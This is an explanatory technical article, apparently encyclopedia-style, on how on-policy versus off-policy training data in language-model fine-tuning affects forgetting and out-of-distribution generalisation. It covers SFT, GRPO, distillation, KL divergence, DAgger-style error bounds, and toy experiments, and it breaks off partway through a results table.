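# On-policy and off-policy training data in fine-tuning language models: effects on forgetting and on unfamiliar tasks

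## What on-policy and off-policy training data are

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when a developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further, on far less text, to do particular jobs such as following instructions, solving mathematics problems or operating software tools. Researchers call the fine-tuning data on-policy when the model being trained writes it. The developer samples responses from the model, scores them, and trains the model on the result. Data written by people or by a different model is off-policy.

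The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. They have become more important for language models since 2025, when several groups reported that training with on-policy data preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than training with off-policy data. Other researchers dispute how much of that effect comes from the data.

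### A language model as a policy

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one, appends it, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

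π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the two-token response has probability 0.3.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the partial response, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The next state is always the current text with the chosen token added, whereas in most reinforcement learning the next state also depends on chance. A rollout is one complete response that a model writes during training. The starting model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, also called the "base model" or "initial policy".

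### Three kinds of training and their losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down by adjusting the model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt and a response that somebody wrote beforehand, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that response:

SFT loss = −E( log π(y | x) ), with y from a fixed dataset

E stands for an average over the data. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, with one term per token. In the two-token example the terms are 0.51 and 0.69, which add up to 1.20. Training lowers the sum by making each token more probable after the tokens before it, which also come from the dataset. The model therefore learns to predict token fifty from forty-nine tokens that it didn't write, but in use it must continue from forty-nine tokens of its own. A person or another model can write the dataset's responses.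 Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, took their SFT responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than any they fine-tuned, and kept only the correct ones.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the responses and something else scores them. Most of the studies that matter here use a reward that a simple program can check: does the final answer match the known one, does the code pass its tests, does the reply have the required format? A correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the loss in a form that lines up with the SFT loss:

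RL loss = −E( A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ), with y sampled from π itself

A is the advantage, meaning a response's reward relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. GRPO, the RL variant most of these studies use, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if one of four responses is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct response more probable and the wrong ones less so.

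The two losses differ only in where y comes from and in the factor A. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained with a simplified method they call 1–0 Reinforce, in which A is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong responses then drop out of the loss, so this reinforcement learning method amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just written.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. The teacher supplies its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, which carries more information than a single correct token. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the loss so that the author of the text is a free choice, ρ:

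distillation loss = E( average over the tokens of y of D(student, teacher) ), with y from ρ

D is some measure of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities. Distillation is off-policy if ρ is the teacher and on-policy if ρ is the student. In the on-policy case, the student writes a response, right or wrong, and the teacher scores every token. Nothing else has to change between the two, so comparing them tests the effect of who wrote the training data more cleanly than comparing SFT with RL.

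*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. RL is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a coach grades each move.

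The teacher need not be a stronger model than the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information, such as a worked solution or a demonstration. Song and Zheng (2026) call this information "privileged" in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, because the student will not normally have it when deployed.

### Who wrote the response, and what signal comes with it

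The name of a training method usually covers both who wrote the text and what the training does with it. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates these as the "state source" and the "signal source". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, and sort the field first by who wrote the text, then by the type of signal. The main methods divide as follows.

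| Method | Who wrote the response | Signal | Policy status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, in advance | The written token at each position | Off-policy |
| Self-SFT | The starting model, once; only correct responses stay in | The written token | Off-policy after the first update |
| Iterative-SFT | The current model at the start of each epoch; only correct responses stay in | The written token | Approximately on-policy |
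| GRPO | The current model at each step | One reward per response, relative to its group | On-policy |
| Preference training on fixed pairs | People or other models, in advance | Which of two responses is better | Off-policy |
| Preference training on fresh pairs | The current model | Which of two responses is better | On-policy |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each position | Off-policy |
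| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each position | On-policy |

Preference training can be on-policy or off-policy because its loss does not depend on which model or person wrote the responses. It raises the probability of a better response relative to a worse response to the same prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues used one such method, SimPO, with correct responses from their SFT dataset and incorrect ones from an outside model, which made their version off-policy. It would have been on-policy if they had sampled both responses from the model being trained.

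The signals also differ in how much information they carry. A checkable reward is one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens, and it does not show where the error is in a wrong solution. According to Thinking Machines, an RL reward carries a fixed number of bits per response, regardless of length, while the information from a teacher grows with the number of tokens.

Chen and colleagues list three differences between SFT and GRPO: the source of the text, the advantage factor, and a penalty that RL often includes for moving away from the starting model. Piskorz and colleagues add the density of the training signal and the optimisation settings. If an experiment only compares SFT with GRPO and finds that GRPO does less damage, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible. Much of the disagreement in this literature stems from this problem, and the better experiments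 change one factor at a time.

Papers sometimes use "offline" and "off-policy" interchangeably. Strictly, offline training uses a fixed dataset, while "off-policy" describes the data's source. If a teacher writes new responses at every training step, the data is off-policy but not offline. Shenfeld and colleagues call SFT and SimPO "offline", though "off-policy" would work equally well.

### Degrees of being on-policy

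Every update changes the model, so a response is strictly on-policy only for the exact version that wrote it. The data can then become increasingly off-policy.

Plain GRPO samples new responses at each step, although large training systems often train on responses sampled some updates earlier. Iterative-SFT samples at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts), so by the end of the epoch the model is training on text from a slightly older version of itself. Self-SFT samples only once, from the starting model.

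Self-SFT is off-policy even though the model wrote all of the training data. Researchers at Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a set of general chat prompts, then ran SFT on the unfiltered answers. In expectation the model had nothing to learn from this data, but it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate they tried. Their tentative explanation is that any finite batch of samples differs a little from the distribution it was drawn from, so the first batch changes the model slightly. The dataset is then off-policy, because an earlier version of the model wrote it.

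An old response remains off-policy even if a teacher scores it again. Song and Zheng point out that the teacher's probabilities can be up to date, but the response still passes through the states an earlier student visited. An answer that the teacher starts and the student finishes is also partly off-policy, because the teacher wrote the first half.

Text that the same model generates under a different prompt is a step further from on-policy data. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* instructed models to talk like pirates, then trained the same models on their answers with the pirate instruction removed. The models would hardly ever write such text under an ordinary prompt, so the data is off-policy even though no other model generated it. The post uses the term "off-model" only for SFT on a different model's outputs, which are another kind of off-policy data.

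These stages describe where a text came from, not how probable it is under the model. A second model may produce an answer that the first was quite likely to give, while the pirate answers, which come from the model's own weights, are very improbable without the pirate prompt. Text that a model generated is usually more probable under that model than text from other sources, but an experimenter can vary source and probability separately.

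### KL divergence

To measure how far apart two models are, nearly all of these studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options v,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

The sum is weighted by P's probabilities, so its value is an average over samples from P, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives it in that form. In practice, people estimate it by drawing text from P, computing the text's log-probability under both models, and averaging the difference. The exact value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change it.

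Take a starting model that opens its solutions with "First" half the time and with "Let" the other half. After fine-tuning it opens with "First" 99% of the time and "Let" 1%. With natural logarithms, the two orders give:

KL(start ‖ tuned) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61

KL(tuned ‖ start) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) = 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64

Both figures measure the same change, but one is two and a half times the other. Putting the starting model first averages over what that model used to write, and the tuned model now almost never writes half of that. The average with the tuned model first is over what it writes now, which is nearly always something the starting model also wrote often. As the probability of "Let" fell to zero, the larger figure would grow without limit, while the smaller one would level off at about 0.69.

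This literature uses KL divergence both to measure drift, meaning how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its starting point, and as a loss that measures the gap between the model and a target it should match. Shenfeld and colleagues compute drift on prompts from the new task. In both uses, "forward" KL usually puts the fixed distribution first (the starting model or the teacher), and "reverse" KL puts the model being trained first. SFT minimizes a forward KL, since, as Chen and colleagues note, its loss equals KL(target ‖ model) plus a constant, where the target is the distribution the responses came from. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty is a reverse KL.

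People tend to associate off-policy training with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues trace this habit to estimating the divergence from single sampled tokens, where a token from the teacher gives an estimate of forward KL and a token from the student gives an estimate of reverse KL. Researchers who use the full set of probabilities over the vocabulary can choose either direction with either kind of data. Piskorz and colleagues trained all four combinations, so they can separate the effect of the data source from the effect of the KL direction, which other studies cannot do.

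### Forgetting, and performance on unfamiliar tasks

Forgetting is a decline, after fine-tuning, in abilities the starting model had, and retention is its opposite. Chen and colleagues define two quantities, gain and drop, that most other studies use in some form. Gain is accuracy on the new task after training minus accuracy before. Drop is accuracy before training minus accuracy after, averaged over a set of other tasks.

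In Nie's small study of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the new task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study measured retention with TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Gain | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | | |
| After mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 6.4 points | −0.15 points |
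| After deliberately harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | −2.8 points | 6.35 points |

The negative drop after mild SFT means that the retention scores rose slightly on average. The score fell slightly on one test and improved slightly on the other.

The choice of tests matters as much as the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense, IFEval for following explicit instructions, and HumanEval for writing short programs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) uses the same six. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, on the grounds that fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. A five-point drop therefore doesn't represent the same loss in studies that use different tests.

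A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold the gain on the new task roughly equal. Shenfeld and colleagues did this by training dozens of models with different settings for each method and tracing the best retention each method achieved at every level of new-task performance. Comparing one SFT run with one RL run is much weaker evidence, since SFT runs with similar gains can differ widely in retention.

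Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how well a newly trained skill carries over to tasks unlike those in the training data. To measure it, a researcher trains a model on one version of a task, then tests it on a harder version, the same game with a rule changed, or a different domain that calls for similar reasoning. Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, suits this because researchers can train a model on easy puzzles and test it on harder ones.

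Piskorz and colleagues measure forgetting on seven benchmarks that they accurately call "out-of-distribution", since the benchmarks lie outside the fine-tuning data, but the term can mislead. A fall in those scores means the model has lost an ability it had, whereas a poor score on harder Countdown puzzles means it has failed to extend one it has just learned. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In Piskorz and colleagues' distillation runs, which model wrote the training text made little difference to forgetting, but students trained on their own text did better on the harder puzzles.

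## Theory: how errors build up when a model writes its own text

The oldest argument for on-policy data comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. SFT trains a model to continue prefixes (the prompt plus the text so far) from the training set, but in use the model has to continue prefixes that contain its own writing, including its mistakes. If every worked solution in the training set adds up correctly, the model never practices writing the line after a wrong sum. Once it makes a mistake, it is continuing text unlike any it was trained on, which makes another mistake more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias or error amplification.

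Zhao and colleagues distinguish between a model's ability to reach useful prefixes and its ability to give a good next token enough probability at those prefixes. SFT trains the second ability on prefixes from another source, which helps little if the model seldom reaches those prefixes by itself.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

An expert demonstrates a task of T steps, each of which carries a penalty between 0 and 1. A learner trained on the demonstrations chooses a different action from the expert at an average rate of e per step, measured over the states the expert visits. How much larger can the total penalty be when the learner performs the task itself than when the expert does?

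Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the expert. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t, the learner's error rate at that step. After the mistake it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it gets everything from there on wrong, which costs at most T. Adding up over the steps gives

extra cost ≤ T · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = T · Te = T²e

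Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) used it as the starting point for a new algorithm. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, if somebody corrected the model's text after every token, the model would make Te = 0.1 mistakes per response on average. Without the corrections, the bound allows a loss of up to T²e = 10.

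The figure of 10 applies only if the errors come early. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a rate of 0.1 at the first step and zero at all the others. One response in ten would then go wrong at the first token and never recover. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner still never recovers, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.9. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the quadratic growth occurs. For the same e and T, its formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

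### DAgger: corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs as follows:

1. Train a first learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task and record every state it visits. In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, to keep a poor learner away from states that a better one would never see.
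3. Ask the expert what it would do in each recorded state.
4. Add these answers to the dataset, keeping those from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the whole dataset and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever learner does best on validation data.

For a language model, this means that the learner writes part of a solution, possibly with an error, and the expert supplies the next token. On-policy distillation is a similar, newer method that uses a teacher model as the expert. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies DAgger itself to language-model agents.

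The new bound needs one more quantity. Let u be the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and let e now be the learner's error rate on its own states. Then

extra cost ≤ uTe

The proof starts from a run in which the expert takes every step. The learner then takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on until it takes all T. Each handover changes who makes one decision. The learner and the expert differ on that decision with probability e_t, and a difference adds at most u.

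If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the bound for the running example falls from 10 to 0.1. If the model takes about five steps to recover, u is about 5 and the bound is about 0.5. If it can never recover, u is 100 and the bound is back at 10. The improvement from quadratic to linear growth therefore depends on the model being able to recover from its mistakes.

The two bounds also use different error rates. The first e is the learner's error rate on the expert's prefixes, while the second is its error rate on its own prefixes, which can contain mistakes and may make 0.001 much harder to reach. DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the learners does nearly as well as the best single policy on all the states collected, though that policy could still be poor.

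Mistakes in text may not be recoverable. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the argument about recoverability applies to language models that cannot backtrack, because a wrong token stays in the prefix. However, a model with enough room can write that the last step was wrong and redo it, in which case u is roughly the penalty for the correction. A model that must answer in a single word cannot do this.

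DAgger also assumes an expert who gives good advice in any situation, which a teacher model may not do. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that teachers guide students less well as the student's own prefix gets longer. The paper offers one possible mechanism, for a student that minimises its average reverse KL to several teachers, one of which can be its own starting model. The optimal student gives each response a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Disagreement between teachers reduces a response's share, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. If the teachers disagree about how to continue a correct opening, that opening loses weight with every further token, and an incorrect opening whose continuation they agree on can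 become more probable than the correct one.

### When length stops mattering

The T² bound long served as the standard theoretical reason for preferring DAgger and its relatives to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for the loss that SFT uses, known as log loss. Their bound has no term for length under these conditions:

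- The set of policies that the learner can represent, Π, includes the expert's own.
- The total reward for a response stays within a fixed range R, however long the response is. A single mark for the final answer satisfies this.
- The complexity of Π does not grow with length. It helps that a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, whereas a learner with a separate policy for each step would fail this condition.

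For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, n demonstrations then give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05, R = 1 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the responses run to 100 tokens or 10,000.

The older analysis bounds the average error per step and then multiplies it by the length of the response. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the response. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is writing, because their texts are identical up to the first departure. The bound therefore doesn't grow when the learner continues from its own prefixes rather than the expert's.

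The T² bound is still correct for a fixed e. If e stays at 0.001 while T rises from 100 to 1,000, the chance of at least one departure rises from about 10% to 63%. Under the three conditions, though, e changes with T, because with the same number of demonstrations, the rate of first mistakes per token has to fall as the responses get longer.

If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows linearly with T. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound for all sets of policies, even if it can ask the expert what to do and mistakes are easy to repair. When the expert's choices vary at random, as a language model's do, learning is slower (the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n), but asking the expert still brings no general advantage.

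Their experiments partly support this. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed roughly flat as they raised the length from 50 to 500 steps. They also trained small GPT-2 models to close sequences of brackets in the right order, and there the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, also grew. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theorem less reassuring about language. A long proof is usually harder than a short one, so the condition on complexity may often fail.

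Foster and colleagues also constructed cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one two-step task, which they call "somewhat contrived", the expert's first move is extremely complex and the second can repair any error in the first. A learner that only has demonstrations must master the first move, while a DAgger learner can get it wrong and learn the repair.

### Small students and noisy teachers

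The first condition fails when a small student imitates a large teacher whose behaviour it cannot fully represent. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case for token sequences in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the gap between teacher and student by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities the two give to whole responses. If the best available student is at a distance of 0.001, next-token training with log loss can, even with unlimited data, settle on a student whose distance is of order 0.001 times the response length in tokens, or about 0.1 for 100 tokens.

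On-policy data alone does not always stop errors from building up. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses, including the losses used in online imitation, can be worse than the best student by a factor of order T. Methods that avoid this exist in theory but are computationally impractical. Di and colleagues summarise a more favourable result from Viano and colleagues (2026), in which a student that cannot represent the expert's policy can still match the expert's reward through on-policy training, provided that it can represent how valuable each action is.

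*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a direct reply to Foster and colleagues, keeps the student capable but makes the expert unreliable. At each step, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and noise with probability η, and the student tries to learn the good policy. With η = 0.01, about 37% of 100-token demonstrations contain no noise, but only one in 23,000 does at 1,000 tokens. A student that has only demonstrations therefore rarely sees what the good policy would do late in a noise-free response, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with response length.

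A student that writes its own prefixes can keep them clean and ask the expert for the next token there. Each answer is right about 99% of the time, so the student can identify the good choice by collecting enough answers. The number of rounds then grows only polynomially, roughly as T². This version of the theorem assumes the student knows the noise distribution. Another version drops that assumption but requires a good deterministic policy and a limit on the noise.

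Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the steps written out. With a clean teacher, most methods succeeded and SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' result suggests it would. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of an error at each token and made everything after the first error random. Neither SFT nor standard on-policy distillation learned anything in over a million interactions, but their own variant of on-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy. It differs from the standard method mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling, which leaves fewer errors in the prefixes.

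In a second test, a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 student learned school mathematics from a 1-billion-parameter teacher. With ordinary sampling from the teacher, all the on-policy methods substantially outperformed SFT. When the researchers raised the teacher's sampling randomness until its accuracy fell from 60% to 0%, only the reverse-KL version of the new method learned anything. Standard on-policy distillation failed, so on-policy data wasn't enough by itself. Both kinds of noise are far harsher than a normal teacher's mistakes.

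### Why should a model's own samples help?

In DAgger, the expert answers new questions in every round, so the learner gains new information. In much reinforcement learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of responses only once. A developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores the policy's own samples. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than its training data, and that sampling from the policy adds none. This raises the question of why a developer would not train the policy on the comparisons directly.

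"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proves that training through a reward model and training directly produce the same policy in an idealised case, where reward models and policies can express the same functions and every stage of training reaches its optimum. The title refers to this result, because both methods maximise the likelihood of the same data.

In practice the routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues showed this by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with one preference-training method, DPO, using the same settings and number of steps. The off-policy runs used the original preference pairs. For the on-policy runs, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same original pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the on-policy models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the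 off-policy models' across different amounts of preference data.

Several explanations fit the results poorly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for on-policy training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples made the optimisation easier. A penalty for moving away from the starting model could not explain the gap either, because both kinds of run had the same penalty.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than producing one. For example, a reader can recognise a good summary without being able to write it. When judging is simpler, a reward model can learn a simple rule from relatively few comparisons, and on-policy training only has to search among policies that are optimal under some simple rule. Direct training searches among all policies and needs more data to find an equally good one. On-policy sampling is then a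 practical way to train the model to follow the learned rule, and it needs no new information.

They ran three tests of this idea. First, reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They then cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one should be about as easy as judging one, and the on-policy advantage shrank to about one point at most. Finally, they kept the summarisation task but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a particular human summary, and on-policy training brought no improvement. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out.

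The two-word result is ambiguous because the older theory predicts it too: errors have almost no room to build up in a two-word text. The ROUGE-L test separates the two explanations better, since it makes judging harder without relying on shorter responses, but it covers only one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

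### Unfamiliar tasks, and the missing starting model

If errors build up as Ross and colleagues describe, on-policy data should help most where responses are long and the model makes many mistakes. Harder versions of a familiar task usually fit that description, but the theorems assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as training prompts, so they don't cover these harder versions. The theorems concern unfamiliar prefixes that the model itself generates, not unfamiliar tasks. The argument about judging and producing answers suggests another route to OOD generalisation, because a simple rule for judging answers may still hold on problems that are harder to solve.

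*Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 3-billion-parameter one. On-policy distillation scored 4.8 points higher than SFT on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data, and 5.5, 2.0 and 2.5 points higher on three outside sets of competition problems. The 2.5-point gain equals one question on a 40-question test. On-policy distillation helped on unfamiliar problems, but not clearly more than on familiar ones. The two methods also differed in their training signal, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gain.

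The imitation bounds do not cover forgetting. They measure performance only on the task that the expert demonstrated and do not include the starting model, so a learner that copied the expert perfectly but lost every other ability would have a shortfall of zero.

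## Theory and toy models: why learning from one's own samples changes a model less

A theory of forgetting has to include the starting model, and two groups proposed such theories in 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training a model on its own correct responses moves it to the nearest policy that solves the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that SFT and RL minimise KL divergences in opposite directions, and that RL's direction preserves old behaviour. Both groups tested their ideas on toy models whose whole output distribution they could compute.

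### Keeping only the right answers

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt. One is wrong and has probability 0.5. The right answers A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Rejection sampling draws answers from the model and throws away the wrong ones. The right answers keep their old proportions, so their probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Lemma 5.1 in Shenfeld and colleagues' paper is that this filtered distribution is the closest one to the current model among all those that are always right. The proof is short. Let p be the current model, p(S) the total probability it gives to right answers, and p_S the filtered distribution. Every right answer has p(y) = p(S) · p_S(y), so for any always-right distribution q,

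KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is p_S. In the example, −log 0.5 = 0.69 is the unavoidable cost of always being right. Other always-right policies cost more:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL(policy ‖ current model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
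| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

How far off-policy data moves a model depends on which correct answers the teacher gives. If the teacher always answers C, all the SFT data is correct, but a student that copies it exactly moves more than four times as far as the filtered policy. A teacher that always answers A does much less harm.

The smallest change that solves the task is also larger for harder tasks. If the model is right only 1% of the time, even the filtered policy has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original model, so a model that nearly always fails has no nearby solution.

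### From filtering to policy gradient

Policy gradient is the family of RL methods that includes GRPO. With a reward of 1 or 0, Shenfeld and colleagues show that each update is a gradient step of SFT towards the current model's own filtered distribution. They describe training as two alternating moves:

1. Filter the current policy, which gives the nearest always-right distribution.
2. Find the policy that best fits this distribution, among those the model can represent.

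Under suitable conditions, repeating these moves converges to the policy with the smallest KL(policy ‖ starting model) among those that are always right (Theorem 5.2). The paper calls this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor". It requires no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, because each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. It covers a single choice from a finite set of answers. The representable policies must form an exponential family, which has a particular geometry that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The family must also contain a policy that is always right, yet every policy in it gives every answer some probability, including the wrong ones. Taken literally, these requirements conflict, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about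 a limit that training approaches.

The fit in step 2 must also be exact. Shenfeld and colleagues add a version that allows errors as long as their total is finite, but this claim seems too strong. Suppose one early error swaps the probabilities of A and C. Even if every later step is exact, filtering will preserve the swapped proportions, so training ends at the wrong policy.

Ordinary gradient steps are far from exact fits. In the four-answer example, suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and is trained with the exact policy gradient in very small steps. When it reaches 99% accuracy, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.88, 0.09 and 0.02, while the nearest policy with that accuracy has about 0.59, 0.30 and 0.10. The KL from the starting model is 0.84, compared with a minimum of 0.64. The trained model is still much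 closer to the starting model than a student that copies a teacher who always answers C.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain this drift in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. A common right answer turns up in more samples than a rare one, so it receives more of each update, which makes it more common still. When they used GRPO to train a softmax policy with three right answers, its probability eventually concentrated on the answer that was most likely at the start. When the right answers started out equally likely, chance differences in the samples determined which one came to dominate.

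The reward doesn't prevent this, because every policy that is always right gets the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that adding a KL penalty singles out the filtered policy, but only in the limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero, and only if the model can represent that policy. When it can't, a weak penalty can favour a worse compromise. In one of his examples, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the starting model's proportions among right answers, while another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The second policy scores higher on the objective once the penalty's weight falls below about 0.06. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that the pressure to concentrate comes from the expected reward itself, and that the KL penalty only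 opposes it.

The nearest policy is not necessarily the best one for unfamiliar tasks. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions makes some of the right answers unusable, giving each right answer equal probability yields the highest worst-case success rate. If answer A stops working in the four-answer example, the equal-probability policy still succeeds 67% of the time, the filtered policy 40%, and the policy that gradient steps reached about 11%. Staying close to the starting model and being robust to change are separate goals, and policy gradient may do worse on robustness.

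### ParityMNIST

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed to train many models to convergence. Doing this with RL on language models would take too much compute, so they built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, just as a mathematics problem can have many correct solutions.

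They first trained the network on 500 digit images, with labels drawn at random from those of the right parity, and on 500 images from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. An extra input marked which task each image belonged to. They then fine-tuned the network on parity alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot. The fine-tuning methods were:

- GRPO, with and without a KL penalty.
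- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1.
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5.
- SFT on "oracle" labels, chosen to keep the network as close as possible to where it started.

The experiment used 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs for each method, which gave about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved partway through training. At high parity accuracy, models trained with GRPO forgot less than those trained with SFT on either arbitrary labelling.

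This was close to a worst case for SFT. A network that had learned the first stage perfectly would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. Always answering 0 would mean a KL of about 1.6 from that starting distribution, while leaving the label probabilities unchanged would mean a KL of zero. Human demonstrations and a teacher model's solutions may be closer to what the student would write.

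The two arbitrary labellings produced different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting. However, when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL(start ‖ tuned), measured on the parity task, the SFT and GRPO models fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They then tried other measures of change in the same way:

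| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start ‖ tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ start) | 0.93 |
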